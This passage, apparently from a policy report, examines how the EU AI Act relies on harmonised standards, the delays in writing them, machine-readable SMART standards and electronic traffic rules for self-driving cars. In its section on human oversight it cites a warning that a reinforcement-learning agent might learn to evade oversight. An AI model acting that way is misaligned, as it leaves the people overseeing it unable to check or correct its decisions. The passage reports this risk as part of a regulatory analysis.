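Coglianese concedes that companies can game any kind of rule. He thinks performance standards make gaming more tempting because they focus attention on a specific target, and he recommends that regulators watch how companies use their freedom. NCC Group argues that a structured safety case makes manipulation harder because a regulator can see which claims rest on weak evidence. The gaps in the Nimrod safety case were visible, however, and the people responsible accepted it anyway.

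The remaining objection is that guidance gradually turns into rules, as happened with solicitors in England and Wales. Black observes that regulators can become as cautious as companies and settle on conservative interpretations of their own principles. She still wants some detailed rules beneath the principles, and the principles in turn stop companies from exploiting gaps in those rules. Schuett and colleagues go further and treat a gradual move towards rules as desirable.

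Whether hardening is a fault therefore depends on the reason for it. If a regulator has learned from a hundred approvals that one method of testing works, requiring that method saves time. If the regulator requires the method only because its staff know how to check it, companies with better methods have to wait for permission.

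## Leaving the technical detail to standards under the EU AI Act

The European Union has combined broad legal goals with detailed standards since 1985, so its record is a good test of premise 4, that standards bodies can revise technical detail faster than legislators can, without loss of legitimacy. European legislators used to write technical specifications into product law. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, contrasts this "Old Approach" with the "New Approach", under which the law sets "essential requirements" for health and safety and lets manufacturers choose the technical solution.

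The EU AI Act leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks one of three recognised bodies to write them: CEN, its electrical counterpart CENELEC, or ETSI, which specialises in telecommunications. A manufacturer that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must assume that the product meets the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. As with Britain's Approved Codes of Practice, a manufacturer may use another method if it shows that the product complies.

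The presumption runs from the date the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal, as the European Commission (2026) states in a decision on other harmonised standards. It does not begin when CEN or CENELEC publishes the standard. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission first reviews whether the text of an AI standard accurately reflects the law, and publishes the reference if it does.

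Manufacturers have good reason to want the presumption of conformity. More than a thousand standards were developed under the EU's old machinery law, and Mahler describes them as "soft or even hard law". The maker of a hospital delivery robot can look up a tested solution instead of deriving one from a general duty to avoid harm. Under some product laws, following harmonised standards also lets a manufacturer assess its own product instead of having an outside body do it.

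The AI Act of 2024 applies this method to "high-risk" AI systems. These are systems for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and systems that serve a safety function in regulated products. Cars and aircraft mostly stay under their own laws, which are to incorporate corresponding requirements later. In July 2026 legislators moved machinery into this group of products under their own laws. The Act is therefore a direct test of the method for many AI agents, but only an indirect one for self-driving cars.

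### Human oversight, from the law to a draft standard

Article 14 of the Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The people overseeing it must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, avoid trusting its output too readily, override its decisions and stop it safely. The article is precise only about certain systems that identify people from biometric data, for which at least two competent people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

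Suppose an employer uses an AI agent that screens job applications, ranks the candidates and drafts rejection emails. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classifies recruitment agents of this kind as high-risk. If the agent processes 600 applications a day and one recruiter has eight hours to check them, she can spend 48 seconds on each. Article 14 doesn't specify whether that is effective oversight. A standard could set a minimum time for each review, or require a full second review of a random sample. It could also require a test in which the maker plants wrong rankings and counts how many the recruiters catch.

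CEN and CENELEC assigned human oversight to a draft standard, prEN 18229-1, which also covers record-keeping and transparency. A companion draft, prEN 18229-2, covers accuracy and robustness. In January 2026, seven months before the duties were due to apply, both were still confidential working drafts, so an ordinary manufacturer had the legal goal but very little of the detail. Nannini and colleagues therefore describe only the drafts' scope and infer from the Act what the standards would have to contain. They argue that a standard on oversight must deal with agents that carry out many steps without asking for approval at each one. They also warn that an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, might learn to evade oversight.

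### Three years of deadlines

The timeline below combines dates from the Council of the European Union with later dates from the EU's official texts, CEN and CENELEC, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests the standards, with a deadline of April 2025 |
| July 2024 | The EU publishes the AI Act |
| Second quarter of 2025 | The Commission adopts a new request, with a deadline of August 2026 |
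| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC announce a shorter procedure |
| July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the first standard written to support the Act, and legislators postpone the high-risk duties |
| October 2026 | The first standard gains legal effect |

The first deadline was hardly realistic. The Commission puts the average time needed to develop a standard at six years, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), but it gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months. The experts spent the first 14 of those months working without the law's final published text. The second deadline fell in the same month the duties were due to begin, so even if the committee had met it, companies would have had almost no time to read the standards and change their products.

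CEN and CENELEC then decided that six of the most delayed drafts would skip the Formal Vote if the Enquiry was positive. Normally a draft goes through an Enquiry, in which national members and other interested parties comment, and later a Formal Vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that the committee would deal with any comments in the next version, and calls the measure exceptional and temporary. A mistake that a consumer group finds during the Enquiry could therefore still be published. The committee gained time by giving up part of the consensus procedure that is supposed to make its work legitimate, so the two halves of premise 4 conflicted.

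The first standard, EN 18286, took about 38 months from the original request to adoption in July 2026 and gained legal effect three months later. This was faster than the Commission's average of six years, but still too late for the law it supports.

EN 18286 also covers less than its status might suggest. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a standard for setting up and maintaining a quality management system at AI providers. In Coglianese's terms, its requirements are management-based. A recruiter with 48 seconds per application would not learn from such a standard whether that is enough time.

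According to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, the responsible committee, JTC 21, has published 18 documents and has 35 under development. The published documents include a report on environmentally sustainable AI and a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, so the total is a poor measure of how much of the Act the committee has covered.

### Why legislators postponed the duties

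In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties for sensitive uses such as recruitment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first set of duties would have applied.

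Late standards were one official reason. The regulation also lists delays in setting up national authorities and the system for assessing conformity, and guidance was late as well, so the standards bodies were not solely responsible.

The legislature took less than eight months to amend the Act, while the standards committees had been working for more than three years. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees, because changing a date is far easier than working out how to test an AI system for robustness. But premise 4 depends on standards bodies supplying new detail when a technology appears, and they fell behind the timetable that legislators had set for that task.

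The postponement also shows how much a goal-based law can depend on voluntary documents. Under the Act, the duties could have applied without harmonised standards, and companies could have made their own case for compliance, as carmakers must under the new UN rules. Legislators decided that this would cost companies too much and lead to different interpretations across the EU. As a result, job applicants rejected by an AI system must wait another sixteen months for the protection of Article 14.

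The new dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if more standards are late. Some of the remaining work has to happen in sequence, because the Omnibus calls for further standards that are to build on AI Act standards that already have legal effect. These further standards are for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and a product law.

### Products that change after sale

The European method was developed for products such as toys and machines, which usually leave the factory in their final form. A manufacturer assesses the design, declares that it complies and sells many copies. Nannini and colleagues report that legal scholars have found that the AI Act's assumptions fit agents poorly. The Act treats a system as a distinct product with a stable level of risk and a fixed set of responsible parties, whereas an agent may adapt in use, delegate work and operate through other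 companies' software.

The Act lets a maker plan for certain changes and include them in the original assessment. It requires a new assessment for a "substantial modification", which is broadly a change that the maker did not plan for and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose.

The recruitment agent could fall on either side of this line. If it learns from recruiters' corrections, and its maker has tested how far its rankings can shift and records each shift, the maker can argue that this is planned adaptation. If the agent instead gradually comes to favour graduates of one university, and the maker cannot tell when or why this began, nobody can say whether the original assessment still applies. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements.

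That conclusion is a weaker argument against goals in law than it may seem. An employer arguably should not use a recruitment agent whose behaviour nobody can track. The Act's definition of an AI system also covers agents without amendment, because its drafters described functions, such as autonomy and influence on the surroundings, instead of naming a technology. This supports premise 2. It is harder to decide how to assess systems that change often but traceably.

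The Act's transitional rules make this problem more pressing. A maker that lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the new deadline may keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes the design. This spares makers the cost of reworking old products but also gives them a reason not to improve those products.

A standard can be out of date before it is published. Nannini and colleagues describe how security researchers produced detailed surveys of attacks on AI agents after the committee had finished a drafting cycle for its cybersecurity standard, so the working draft did not yet reflect the findings. The committee can add them later, but until then the pacing gap has moved from the statute to the standard.

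### Who sits on the committees

Standards bodies defend their legitimacy by pointing to who takes part. *Standardization and Regulation* (2026), from the German standards organisation DKE, describes a bottom-up process in which committees of independent experts draw on industry, science, public authorities and civil society. These people know the technology, and a standard is more likely to work in practice if its future users have helped to write it.

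Helping to write standards takes time and money, and a large AI company can spare an engineer for years of meetings much more easily than a charity or a small manufacturer. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), in which three business groups set out their views in December 2026, calls for stronger representation of small companies. The Council of the European Union notes that a task group on inclusiveness is meant to help all relevant parties join the work on AI standards.

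Outsiders have had difficulty judging how well this works. One organisation questioned the Commission about transparency at CEN and CENELEC and about the mix of experts in JTC 21, then complained to the European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) followed on 27 November, after the first of the standards had gained legal effect.

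### Private authors and public duties

Even if a standards committee had a fair mix of members, there would still be the question of whether it should decide these matters at all. The required strength of a bolt is mostly a technical question, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, and standards on bias or oversight involve choices about how to treat people.

A recruitment system might wrongly reject 5% of qualified men and 8% of qualified women. The law prohibits discrimination, but an engineer needs to know whether a gap of three percentage points is acceptable, and whether that gap is the right thing to measure. A standards committee that set the limit at two percentage points would decide a political question through a technical requirement. Companies could in principle ignore the limit, but most would follow it to obtain the presumption of conformity.

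One reply is that elected legislators still decide the goals, and the Commission checks each standard before giving it legal effect. The consumer organisation ANEC wants to strengthen this check. In *ANEC's position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* (CEN-CENELEC), it argues that standards must follow political decisions and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for ensuring they respect EU law and fundamental rights. The Commission now relies on outside consultants to assess standards, and ANEC would replace them with a permanent group drawn from several disciplines.

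The strength of this reply depends on the quality of the Commission's review. A reviewer can easily see that a standard omits oversight, but needs considerable expertise to see that its method for testing oversight is weak. Regulators who judge safety cases face the same difficulty. Careful review also takes time, so adding much scrutiny would slow down a method that is meant to be faster than legislation.

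### Paying to read a standard

Legislators publish the law free of charge, but standards bodies sell their documents to fund part of their work. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026) offers EN 18286 for sale. A rejected applicant who wanted to know what the maker had to do to gain the presumption of conformity would have to buy the standard or find another way to read it.

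Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, challenged this arrangement after the Commission refused to give them copies of harmonised standards on toy safety. On 5 March 2024 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in their favour. It reasoned that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects, and that people must be able to find out what the law requires. The European Commission (2024) summarised the judgment as finding that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the standards.

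The case concerned access to documents that the Commission held. The Court's reasoning threatens the income of standards bodies, since few people will pay for a document they can get free from a public authority. However, the Court did not abolish copyright in standards or order the bodies to stop selling them.

International standards make the conflict harder to resolve. CEN often adopts an ISO document as a European standard, and the Commission's 2024 decision gave legal effect to one on the sterile processing of health-care products. Free access to the European version gives away text that ISO sells around the world. If ISO and IEC responded by keeping their documents out of European law, CEN and CENELEC would have to write more standards from scratch, which would take longer. *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012* (Adach, 2026) lists the effect of free access on the use of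 international standards among the problems that led to the current reform.

Standards bodies' need for sales revenue is a practical reason to find them other funding, but a weak reason to charge people to read documents with legal effect. Public money could replace the lost sales, but standards bodies would then depend more on governments and find it harder to present their work as independent.

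### The Commission's fallback

When harmonised standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, which also give a presumption of conformity. They address some of the objections to private standards, because a public institution takes responsibility for the text and publishes it as law.

Common specifications are a less convincing answer to delay. The Commission would need the same technical knowledge as the standards committee, and many of the people who have it work for the companies on that committee. The Omnibus cites the late arrival of common specifications, as well as standards and guidance, to justify the postponement, so the fallback was not ready when legislators might have needed it.

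Critics also worry that common specifications offer a way to bypass the standards bodies. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ, a Greek organisation that promotes open technologies, argues in *Αναθεώρηση του Κανονισμού Τυποποίησης 1025/2012* (2026) that the Commission should use them only as a last resort, in strictly defined cases. It also points out that another recent package, Omnibus IV, proposes a different procedure for adopting them. Having two procedures would be at odds with the reform's aim of simplifying the system.

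### The 2026 reform of European standardisation

The Commission accepts that the system is too slow. It counts long delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the EU's single market, according to KAN's *Standardisation in the context of European policy objectives*. In October 2026 it proposed a new regulation to replace the 2012 one. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had described the plan as part of a wider "European product act", which also covers the general framework for product law and authorities' checks on goods already on sale.

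The proposal would set clearer deadlines and let the Commission turn to other standards organisations for urgent or specialised work. ΕΕΛΛΑΚ considers this especially useful for software, because many of the most important software standards come from organisations that the EU does not officially recognise. Companies could also use interim documents to support their claims of conformity while a committee finishes the full standard.

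Some other changes respond to the legitimacy objections. Standards bodies would have to publish a list of everyone who helped develop each standard, and do more to include small companies, researchers, public authorities and civil society. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026) reports that the proposal would also guarantee free access, through dedicated repositories, to standards developed under EU law. ANEC had warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. The Commission is trying to speed up standard-setting and widen participation at the same time, although wider participation usually means more comments to resolve.

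Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the proposal. The Commission estimates that the proposal would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. If the AI standards had taken four years from the first request, they would have arrived in May 2027, nine months after the high-risk duties were originally due to apply.

Revising an existing standard should be quicker than writing a new one, and premise 4 is mainly about revision. JTC 21 planned to start revising its accelerated standards as soon as they were published, beginning with the comments it had put off. The Commission will also have to review the revised versions and publish new references to them before companies can use those versions to claim the presumption of conformity.

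## Standards written for machines to read

When a committee revises a standard, engineers at every company that uses it have to find the changes, decide what they mean and enter the new requirements into their own software. Janos Koschwitz, who runs digital projects at DKE, says in an interview for *Smart standards* (Schmitz-Kuhl, 2026) that companies often copy passages out of PDF files by hand, which takes time and leads to mistakes. According to premise 5 of the proposal, standards bodies can remove this manual step by encoding standards so that machines interpret them correctly and revisions reach systems at once. ISO and IEC are working on the encoding through their SMART (Standards Machine Applicable, Readable and Transferable) programme.

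### One clause at five levels

A standard for industrial robots might include this clause: "When a person is within one metre of the robot, the arm shall not move faster than 300 millimetres per second." IEC's *Smart Standards* (2023) describes a scale from 0 to 4, with software able to do more with such text at higher levels.

| Level | How the clause appears | What software can do with it |
|---|---|---|
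| 0. Paper | A printed sentence | Nothing |
| 1. Open digital format, such as PDF | The same sentence in a file | Display it and search for the word "faster" |
| 2. Machine-readable document, in a structured format such as XML | The sentence with labels for its clause number, its heading and its links to other clauses | Extract the clause and list it beside clauses from other standards |
| 3. Machine-readable and executable content | A requirement with separate fields for the quantity (arm speed), the maximum (300 mm/s) and the condition (person within 1 m) | Find every speed limit, load the limits into design software and compare them with a design |
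| 4. Machine-interpretable content | The same fields, with links to definitions, exceptions, related clauses and the method of measurement | Work out whether the limit applies to a particular robot and whether the robot meets it |

Only levels 3 and 4 count as SMART, according to IEC and ISO's *IEC‐ISO SMART FAQ* (2022).

At level 2, software can recognise only where the clause begins and which heading it belongs under. At level 3, it can also check a value against the clause. If an engineer enters an arm speed of 280, the software compares it with the limit of 300 and reports a pass.

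Interpreting the clause is harder. Suppose the arm is 0.8 metres long and turns at 0.35 radians per second, so its tip moves at 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28 metres per second, or 280 mm/s. If the engineer then attaches a 0.2-metre gripper, the end of the gripper moves at 350 mm/s, which is over the limit. The level 3 check still reports a pass because nobody has changed the 280 in the speed field. At level 4, the encoded clause would define arm speed as the speed of the fastest point on the arm or anything attached to it. Software with a model of the robot could then recalculate the speed and report the fault.

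The boundary between the two levels is unclear. IEC calls level 3 content "executable", while Puppan, Voit and colleagues (2024), in *The Business Oriented Benefit of SMART Standards in Standard Application Processes*, refer only to "partial execution" at that level. They also describe a speculative level 5, at which an artificial general intelligence would update standards automatically. This would eliminate committee delays, but it would also remove the consensus that gives standards their legitimacy.

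Encoding a standard does not add a number that the committee left out. If the clause said that the arm must move slowly enough to avoid injuring anyone, an editor could label it as a requirement, but software would have nothing to compare with the robot's speed. CEN's *SMART Standards* says that committees will have to write specific, measurable provisions. This is easier for robot speeds than for human oversight of a recruitment system. It is also difficult for a quality management standard like EN 18286, because software can confirm that a company has a procedure but not that the procedure is good.

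Computation will supplement natural language in standards without replacing it, according to the OIML Bulletin (2025), the journal of the international organisation for legal metrology.

### Search tools and chatbots

A company can also give its standards to a language model and ask it questions. *2022 Pilots of the Initiative Digital Standards (IDiS)* (Both, Franke and colleagues, 2023) describes four German pilots. In one, researchers trained language models on about 30,000 standards from DIN, Germany's national standards body, and about 10,000 from the electrical engineering association VDE. The aim was to help people find relevant passages by meaning instead of keyword, and the results were promising.

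A chatbot that answers questions about a standard does not make the standard machine-interpretable. The chatbot works out the meaning of the text each time someone asks, so two companies using different models may get different answers about the gripper. With a level 4 standard, experts would approve one encoding for every company's software to use. If the encoding were wrong, every company would have the same error, and the committee could correct it once.

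Language models weaken the case for encoding everything. If a model can find the speed limit in an ordinary PDF and explain it to an engineer, who then checks the original sentence, the company may not need the clause at level 3. The case for encoding is stronger when software applies the limit without anyone checking. DKE's *Smart Solutions for Standards* (2026) argues that AI needs clearly structured data to work reliably and avoid inventing answers, so companies may use encoded standards and chatbots together. According to Czarny (2026), in *SMART*, VDE and IEC have been testing this combination by connecting IEC standards to companies' internal chatbots.

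### What the standards bodies have built

In 2025 ISO and IEC launched the Single Delivery Unit, their first joint operational unit, to run the programme. The unit has a large backlog, since IEC alone has 12,450 publications and issued 824 in 2025, according to IEC (2026). ISO's *SMART programme update* (2024) describes how ISO and IEC first convert and classify existing text, and experts then validate the result. The unit's director, Francis Pernel, said in *SMART Solutions for Standards*, an interview with DKE (2026), that most of the work so far had gone into the existing catalogue, and that encoding new standards while committees write them was still "work in progress".

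Some CEN and CENELEC groups have drafted standards in a SMART tool since January 2025, and CENELEC's *Transforming European Standards with SMART* announces that these groups can now publish them. The project aims for level 3. It accepts few standards because each needs manual work, and CEN lists several kinds of document that committees cannot yet write in the tool.

The project does not yet cover harmonised standards, which the proposal would rely on most in Europe. Committees can use the tool for a full revision of an ordinary standard, but not for an amendment, which changes only part of one. They also cannot use it for European versions of ISO and IEC standards. CEN is working to extend the tool, but for now the tool can do little to speed up the standards for the AI Act.

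Companies can already buy encoded standards in Germany. Schmitz-Kuhl (2026), in *SMART Standards*, explains that these label each passage as a requirement, a recommendation or a note, and come in ReqIF, a file format for exchanging requirements. Engineers can import the requirements into their existing software and link them to their own specifications. Czarny, who works for the VDE company that sells the service, says that customers can also track changes to individual requirements. If a committee lowered the robot's speed limit, the customer would see the change to that clause without comparing two editions of the standard.

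IEC held its general meeting in Hamburg from 14 to 20 November 2026. Pernel had said in May that the unit aimed to present its first tangible results there, including progress on the shared structure for encoding standards and on encoded content that experts had validated. The results of the chatbot pilot were also due at the meeting. IEC's *Focus Topics Collection* lists a day on smart solutions and a look back at that day, which covers how standards are incorporated into work processes and software.

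### Pilots in factories, power grids and aircraft design

The German pilots of 2022 showed that encoding standards is useful but difficult. The engineering company Schaeffler imported public standards and its own factory standards into its requirements management software. The import worked, but the team had to correct the files first and had trouble displaying figures, tables and formulas. Schaeffler's engineers pointed out that overlooking a single requirement can have serious consequences, so a nearly complete import is not good enough.

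Another pilot used standards for power semiconductors, the components that switch large electric currents. Its software took measurement limits from the standard and applied them when testing a component. The team could export tables, formulas and text, but people still had to do a lot of work on this material and interpret the prose. According to Both and colleagues, many participants felt the digital standard was still "far, far away".

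A more ambitious pilot was meant to compare a product's features with a standard's requirements and report which requirements the product met. In 2023 the team found that encoded standards did not contain enough information for this. By 2024, Puppan and colleagues had described a prototype that made the comparison at each stage of product development. People still made an important part of the judgement, because users could decide which requirements were mandatory and which were optional.

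IEC also describes two Chinese pilots. China Southern Power Grid built a database of standards for transformers and circuit breakers. Its software checks plans for new power projects and warns engineers about noncompliant designs or references to outdated standards. The company also uses the database to compare technical specifications when it buys equipment. In aviation, the China Aero-Polytechnology Establishment connected encoded standards to CATIA, a 3D design program for aircraft and other products. The software selects a suitable standard part, creates a model of it and puts it in the right place in the design. IEC gives no figures for the time these tools saved or the mistakes they made.

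Standards bodies have reached level 3 for some standards, while most companies still work from PDFs at level 1. The aviation tool and the German prototype come closest to level 4, but only for narrow tasks. Selecting a part by its dimensions is much easier to automate than deciding whether an autonomous system has identified enough of the hazards it might face.

### Savings for an imaginary company

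DKE says that, according to "a study in Germany", companies could cut the cost of applying standards by more than 60%. The figure appears to come from a paper by Puppan and colleagues, which DIN and DKE published themselves. Puppan and colleagues calculated the saving for a fictitious engineering company, based largely on assumptions.

The imaginary company handles 240 orders a year and spends 50 hours developing the product for each. Puppan and colleagues count 35 of those hours as work on applying standards, although half of this time goes to documentation. They assume that SMART standards would cut the 35 hours to 18.9 in a cautious scenario and to 12.6 in an optimistic one. They also assume that the company could use less qualified staff for the work and would pay three to five times as much for the standards. The annual cost then falls from €850,000 to €438,240 or €302,160, a saving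 of 48% or 64%.

The lower figure does not follow from the assumptions for the cautious scenario. At 18.9 hours per order and €95 an hour, labour would cost €430,920 a year. Adding €50,000 for the standards brings the total to €480,920, a saving of 43%. The published figure matches the cautious hours combined with the optimistic wages and prices.

The choice of levels matters more than this slip. The calculation compares a company at level 1 with the same company at level 4, which standards bodies have reached only in demonstrations. It also leaves out the cost of the transition. Companies that buy today's level 3 products will probably save less, at least at first.

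Independent measurements are hard to find, partly because companies usually record what they pay for standards but not how long their staff spend using them, as Puppan and colleagues acknowledge. A fair test would give two groups of engineers the same design task, one using PDFs and the other using encoded standards, then compare the hours they took and the requirements they missed.

Users have been interested but uncertain. For its 2023 report, the IEC interviewed 11 organisations, including Ford and the Port of Rotterdam, and found that outsiders were very unclear about what SMART standards were and what they would achieve. The IEC expects small companies to benefit most because they have no standards departments. Puppan and colleagues warn that the costs of the change will be a particular challenge for small companies. Both could be right, since the companies that benefit most may also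 have the least money to install the software that uses encoded standards.

### Engineering tools and machines in operation

Nearly all the uses described so far take place while the product is being designed. For example, an engineer's software contains a robot's speed limit and checks the design against it. The finished robot has its own copy of the limit in its control software, which is not connected to the standard. If a committee lowers the limit from 300 to 200 mm/s, the engineer's software can flag the change the same day, but somebody still has to change the robot's program, test it and obtain any approval the law requires.

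In run-time use, a machine in operation would receive the new limit and apply it itself. IEC mentions this possibility among the future benefits of level 4, which include standards inside individual products and automatic upgrades to new versions. Premise 5 depends on something like this for revisions to reach systems at once.

Immediate changes can be dangerous. Suppose the robot places parts on a conveyor belt moving at 280 mm/s. If its arm slowed to 200 mm/s, it would fall 80 mm further behind the belt every second and might drop parts or hit something. The new limit might be right for robots in general and still cause an accident in this factory. A manufacturer would need to test the revised limit with the rest of the system before letting robots adopt it, so the update would have to wait for much of the work an engineer does now.

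An encoded technical standard for self-driving cars would similarly be a tool for the people who design and test them. Electronic traffic regulations are closer to run-time use because they are official rules for vehicles already on the road.

Design-time encoding also addresses only a small part of the pacing gap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a committee takes 24 months to revise a standard. A manufacturer then takes one month to find and interpret the changes, three to alter and test its product, and two to obtain approval. If encoding cut the month of interpretation to a day, the whole 30-month process would be about 3% shorter. Encoding might help more by leading engineers to overlook fewer requirements, which would make products safer even if it saved no time.

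IEC notes that if standards are updated more often, regulators will have to decide how laws that refer to them should treat new versions. Organisations that test and certify products will also need to agree with manufacturers on when a new version takes effect. IEC expects this to raise manufacturers' costs at first, but thinks automation will eventually reduce them.

### Selling documents or selling access

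DIN's *Medium-sized companies* explains that sales of standards help to finance the writing of them. SMART standards threaten those sales because they are most useful when many companies and software makers can copy the content into their own systems, while standards bodies earn money by controlling copies. The EU court ruling on free access to harmonised standards adds to the pressure on sales.

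IEC proposes to sell licences and services, as software companies do. Customers would pay for access to encoded standards, updates and technical support. IEC would need new tools, staff who can build information models, and round-the-clock customer service. The change could give standards bodies a steadier income, but it would make them responsible for keeping software running.

Some legal terms are still unsettled. The German language-model pilot began with intensive discussions about who could access the standards and the trained model. One purpose of the newer chatbot pilot is to work out licences and a business model for future products. When asked whether SMART would make standards cheaper, IEC and ISO said only that they would define a commercial model reflecting the added value.

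Puppan and colleagues assume that their imaginary company's annual spending on standards would rise from €10,000 to between €30,000 and €50,000. The increase may be worthwhile for a company that saves thousands of hours. A small manufacturer with a few products might reasonably stay with PDFs, though its engineers would still have to find and interpret every revision themselves.

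## Turning traffic law into rules a vehicle can check

A self-driving car entering an unfamiliar street has to work out almost immediately what the law requires there, and no engineer reviews the answer before the car acts on it. Governments and road authorities write traffic rules, so these are not technical standards. But encoding them raises the same problems, so they are a good test of premise 5, that machines can interpret encoded requirements correctly and receive revisions at once.

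### From the road authority to the car

Each developer currently has to collect the traffic rules itself. *Management of Electronic Surface Transport Regulations (METR) Vision* (2021), a draft from ISO's committee on intelligent transport (ISO/TC 204), calls this a large barrier because most countries have thousands of jurisdictions, whose rules can differ. For example, Pennsylvania allowed delivery robots on the sidewalk to travel at 12 mph and weigh 550 pounds, while Florida allowed speeds of 15 mph and Washington limited weight to 120 pounds. A car can also read road signs with its cameras, but signs fade, contradict each other or are blocked by trucks.

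The committee's answer is electronic traffic regulations, which are official traffic rules published as signed, machine-interpretable data. ISO abbreviates the scheme to METR, which is also the name of an unrelated AI evaluation group. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2025), the first part of the ISO 24315 series, sets out how rules get from the authority to the vehicle.

Suppose a town lowers the speed limit outside a school from 50 to 30 km/h between 08:00 and 16:00. The council adopts the rule as usual, and a translator, who may work for the council or another body, turns it into data. For speed limits, *Digital twin use cases* (Soni, Reshad and Kotilainen, 2025), a report for European road authorities, describes an official marking the zone on a digital map and entering the times. The file includes a certificate that identifies the official and their powers, and a digital signature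 that lets the car detect whether the file was forged or later altered. Other organisations collect the rules for an area and distribute them to vehicles.

Most rules can arrive well before the car needs them. The data include the date each rule takes effect, so a car could receive the school limit weeks in advance. Each set of rules also has a freshness period, such as a week, after which the car should stop relying on it. If a crash closes a lane in the meantime, the authority can send an extra rule immediately.

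Part 3 of the series, published in October 2025, makes a unit in the vehicle responsible for working out which rules apply. This unit combines the official data with other information, such as a sign the cameras have seen or rain that triggers a lower limit. If the official data doesn't match what is on the street, the unit sends a discrepancy report so that someone can investigate. ISO's vocabulary gives the example of a parking ban that starts at 08:00 but was encoded as starting at 03:00. The authority can "revoke" the electronic rule, which means declaring that it was never enforceable.

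Until that happens, the same rule exists in the official records, on the sign and in the data. ISO leaves the legal effect of the electronic version to each country, and notes that many places start by publishing electronic rules only as extra information. In those places, a company whose car followed a faulty electronic rule could still be liable for breaking the legally binding one.

### Who has started

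Standard Norway's *New Standard for Management of Electronic Traffic Regulations in the Norwegian Context* introduces NS 8210-1, the first part of a national series that adapts the ISO documents to Norwegian law and to how Norway divides responsibility for its roads. According to Soni and colleagues, Britain set a target of summer 2025 for producing new traffic orders in digital form.

Existing rules will take longer to encode. Sweden has about 240,000 traffic orders and requires authorities to supply them as PDF files. If encoding each one took fifteen minutes, the full set would take 60,000 hours, or roughly 35 years of work for one person.

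The US Federal Highway Administration began work on a data framework for traffic rules in 2019. Five years later, *ADS and Traffic Regulations Voluntary Specifications Development Playbook* (Garrett, Ma and Monteiro, 2024) was still describing how to bring together the people who would write a voluntary specification. ISO's work has also taken longer than planned. The 2021 draft gave the end of 2024 as the target for completion, but in July 2025 Soni and colleagues reported that the committee expected to need at least two more years. They also expect physical signs to remain essential for the foreseeable future, partly because people will still be driving.

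Once such a system works, it could close the pacing gap almost completely for some rules. A car that already obeys speed limits needs no new software to obey a new one. But if a legislature introduced a duty to change lanes when passing a stopped ambulance, the data could only convey the rule, and the manufacturer would still have to program and test the manoeuvre. ISO's series covers how rules are distributed and leaves their content and application to others.

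Some rules are also much easier than others to express as data. Soni and colleagues rate speed limits and lane use as highly suitable for digitisation, and rules about weather and visibility as poorly suited. An authority can publish a speed limit as a number and a place, but a car that must slow down in poor visibility has to judge how poor the visibility is.

### A traffic rule in temporal logic

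Once a car receives a rule, it needs the rule in a form that software can check against the car's movements. According to *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), planning software traditionally represented traffic law geometrically, for example by treating a red light as an obstacle that blocked a piece of road for a certain time. This approach works for fixed rules but does not scale to rules about how several vehicles should behave towards one another.

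Researchers now often write traffic rules in temporal logic, which adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to the ordinary logic of "and", "or" and "if". The rule for a stop sign might become "the car does not enter the junction until it has stood still at the line". Software can check this rule moment by moment, on either a recorded journey or a proposed manoeuvre.

German law requires drivers, in general, to stay far enough back to stop safely if the vehicle in front brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025), which describes a system for checking driving decisions proposed by a language model, encodes the duty roughly like this:

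*Always: if another vehicle is ahead, the gap to it is greater than d.*

The logic fits on one line, and the difficulty lies in choosing *d*. Suppose both cars are travelling at speed *v*. The car in front brakes with deceleration *b* and covers *v*²/(2*b*) before it stops. The car behind travels *v·t* during its reaction time *t*, then another *v*²/(2*a*) while braking with deceleration *a*. To avoid a collision, it must start far enough back to make up the difference:

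*d = v·t + v²/(2a) − v²/(2b)*

At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), different assumptions give very different distances.

| Reaction time | Own braking | Braking of the car in front | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 9 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 20 m |
| 0.4 s | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 31 m |
| 0.3 s | 8 m/s² | Stops instantly | 65 m |

*SanDRA* uses the reaction time and own-vehicle braking shown in the third row; the other values are illustrative. A human driver following the two-second rule would leave 60 metres.

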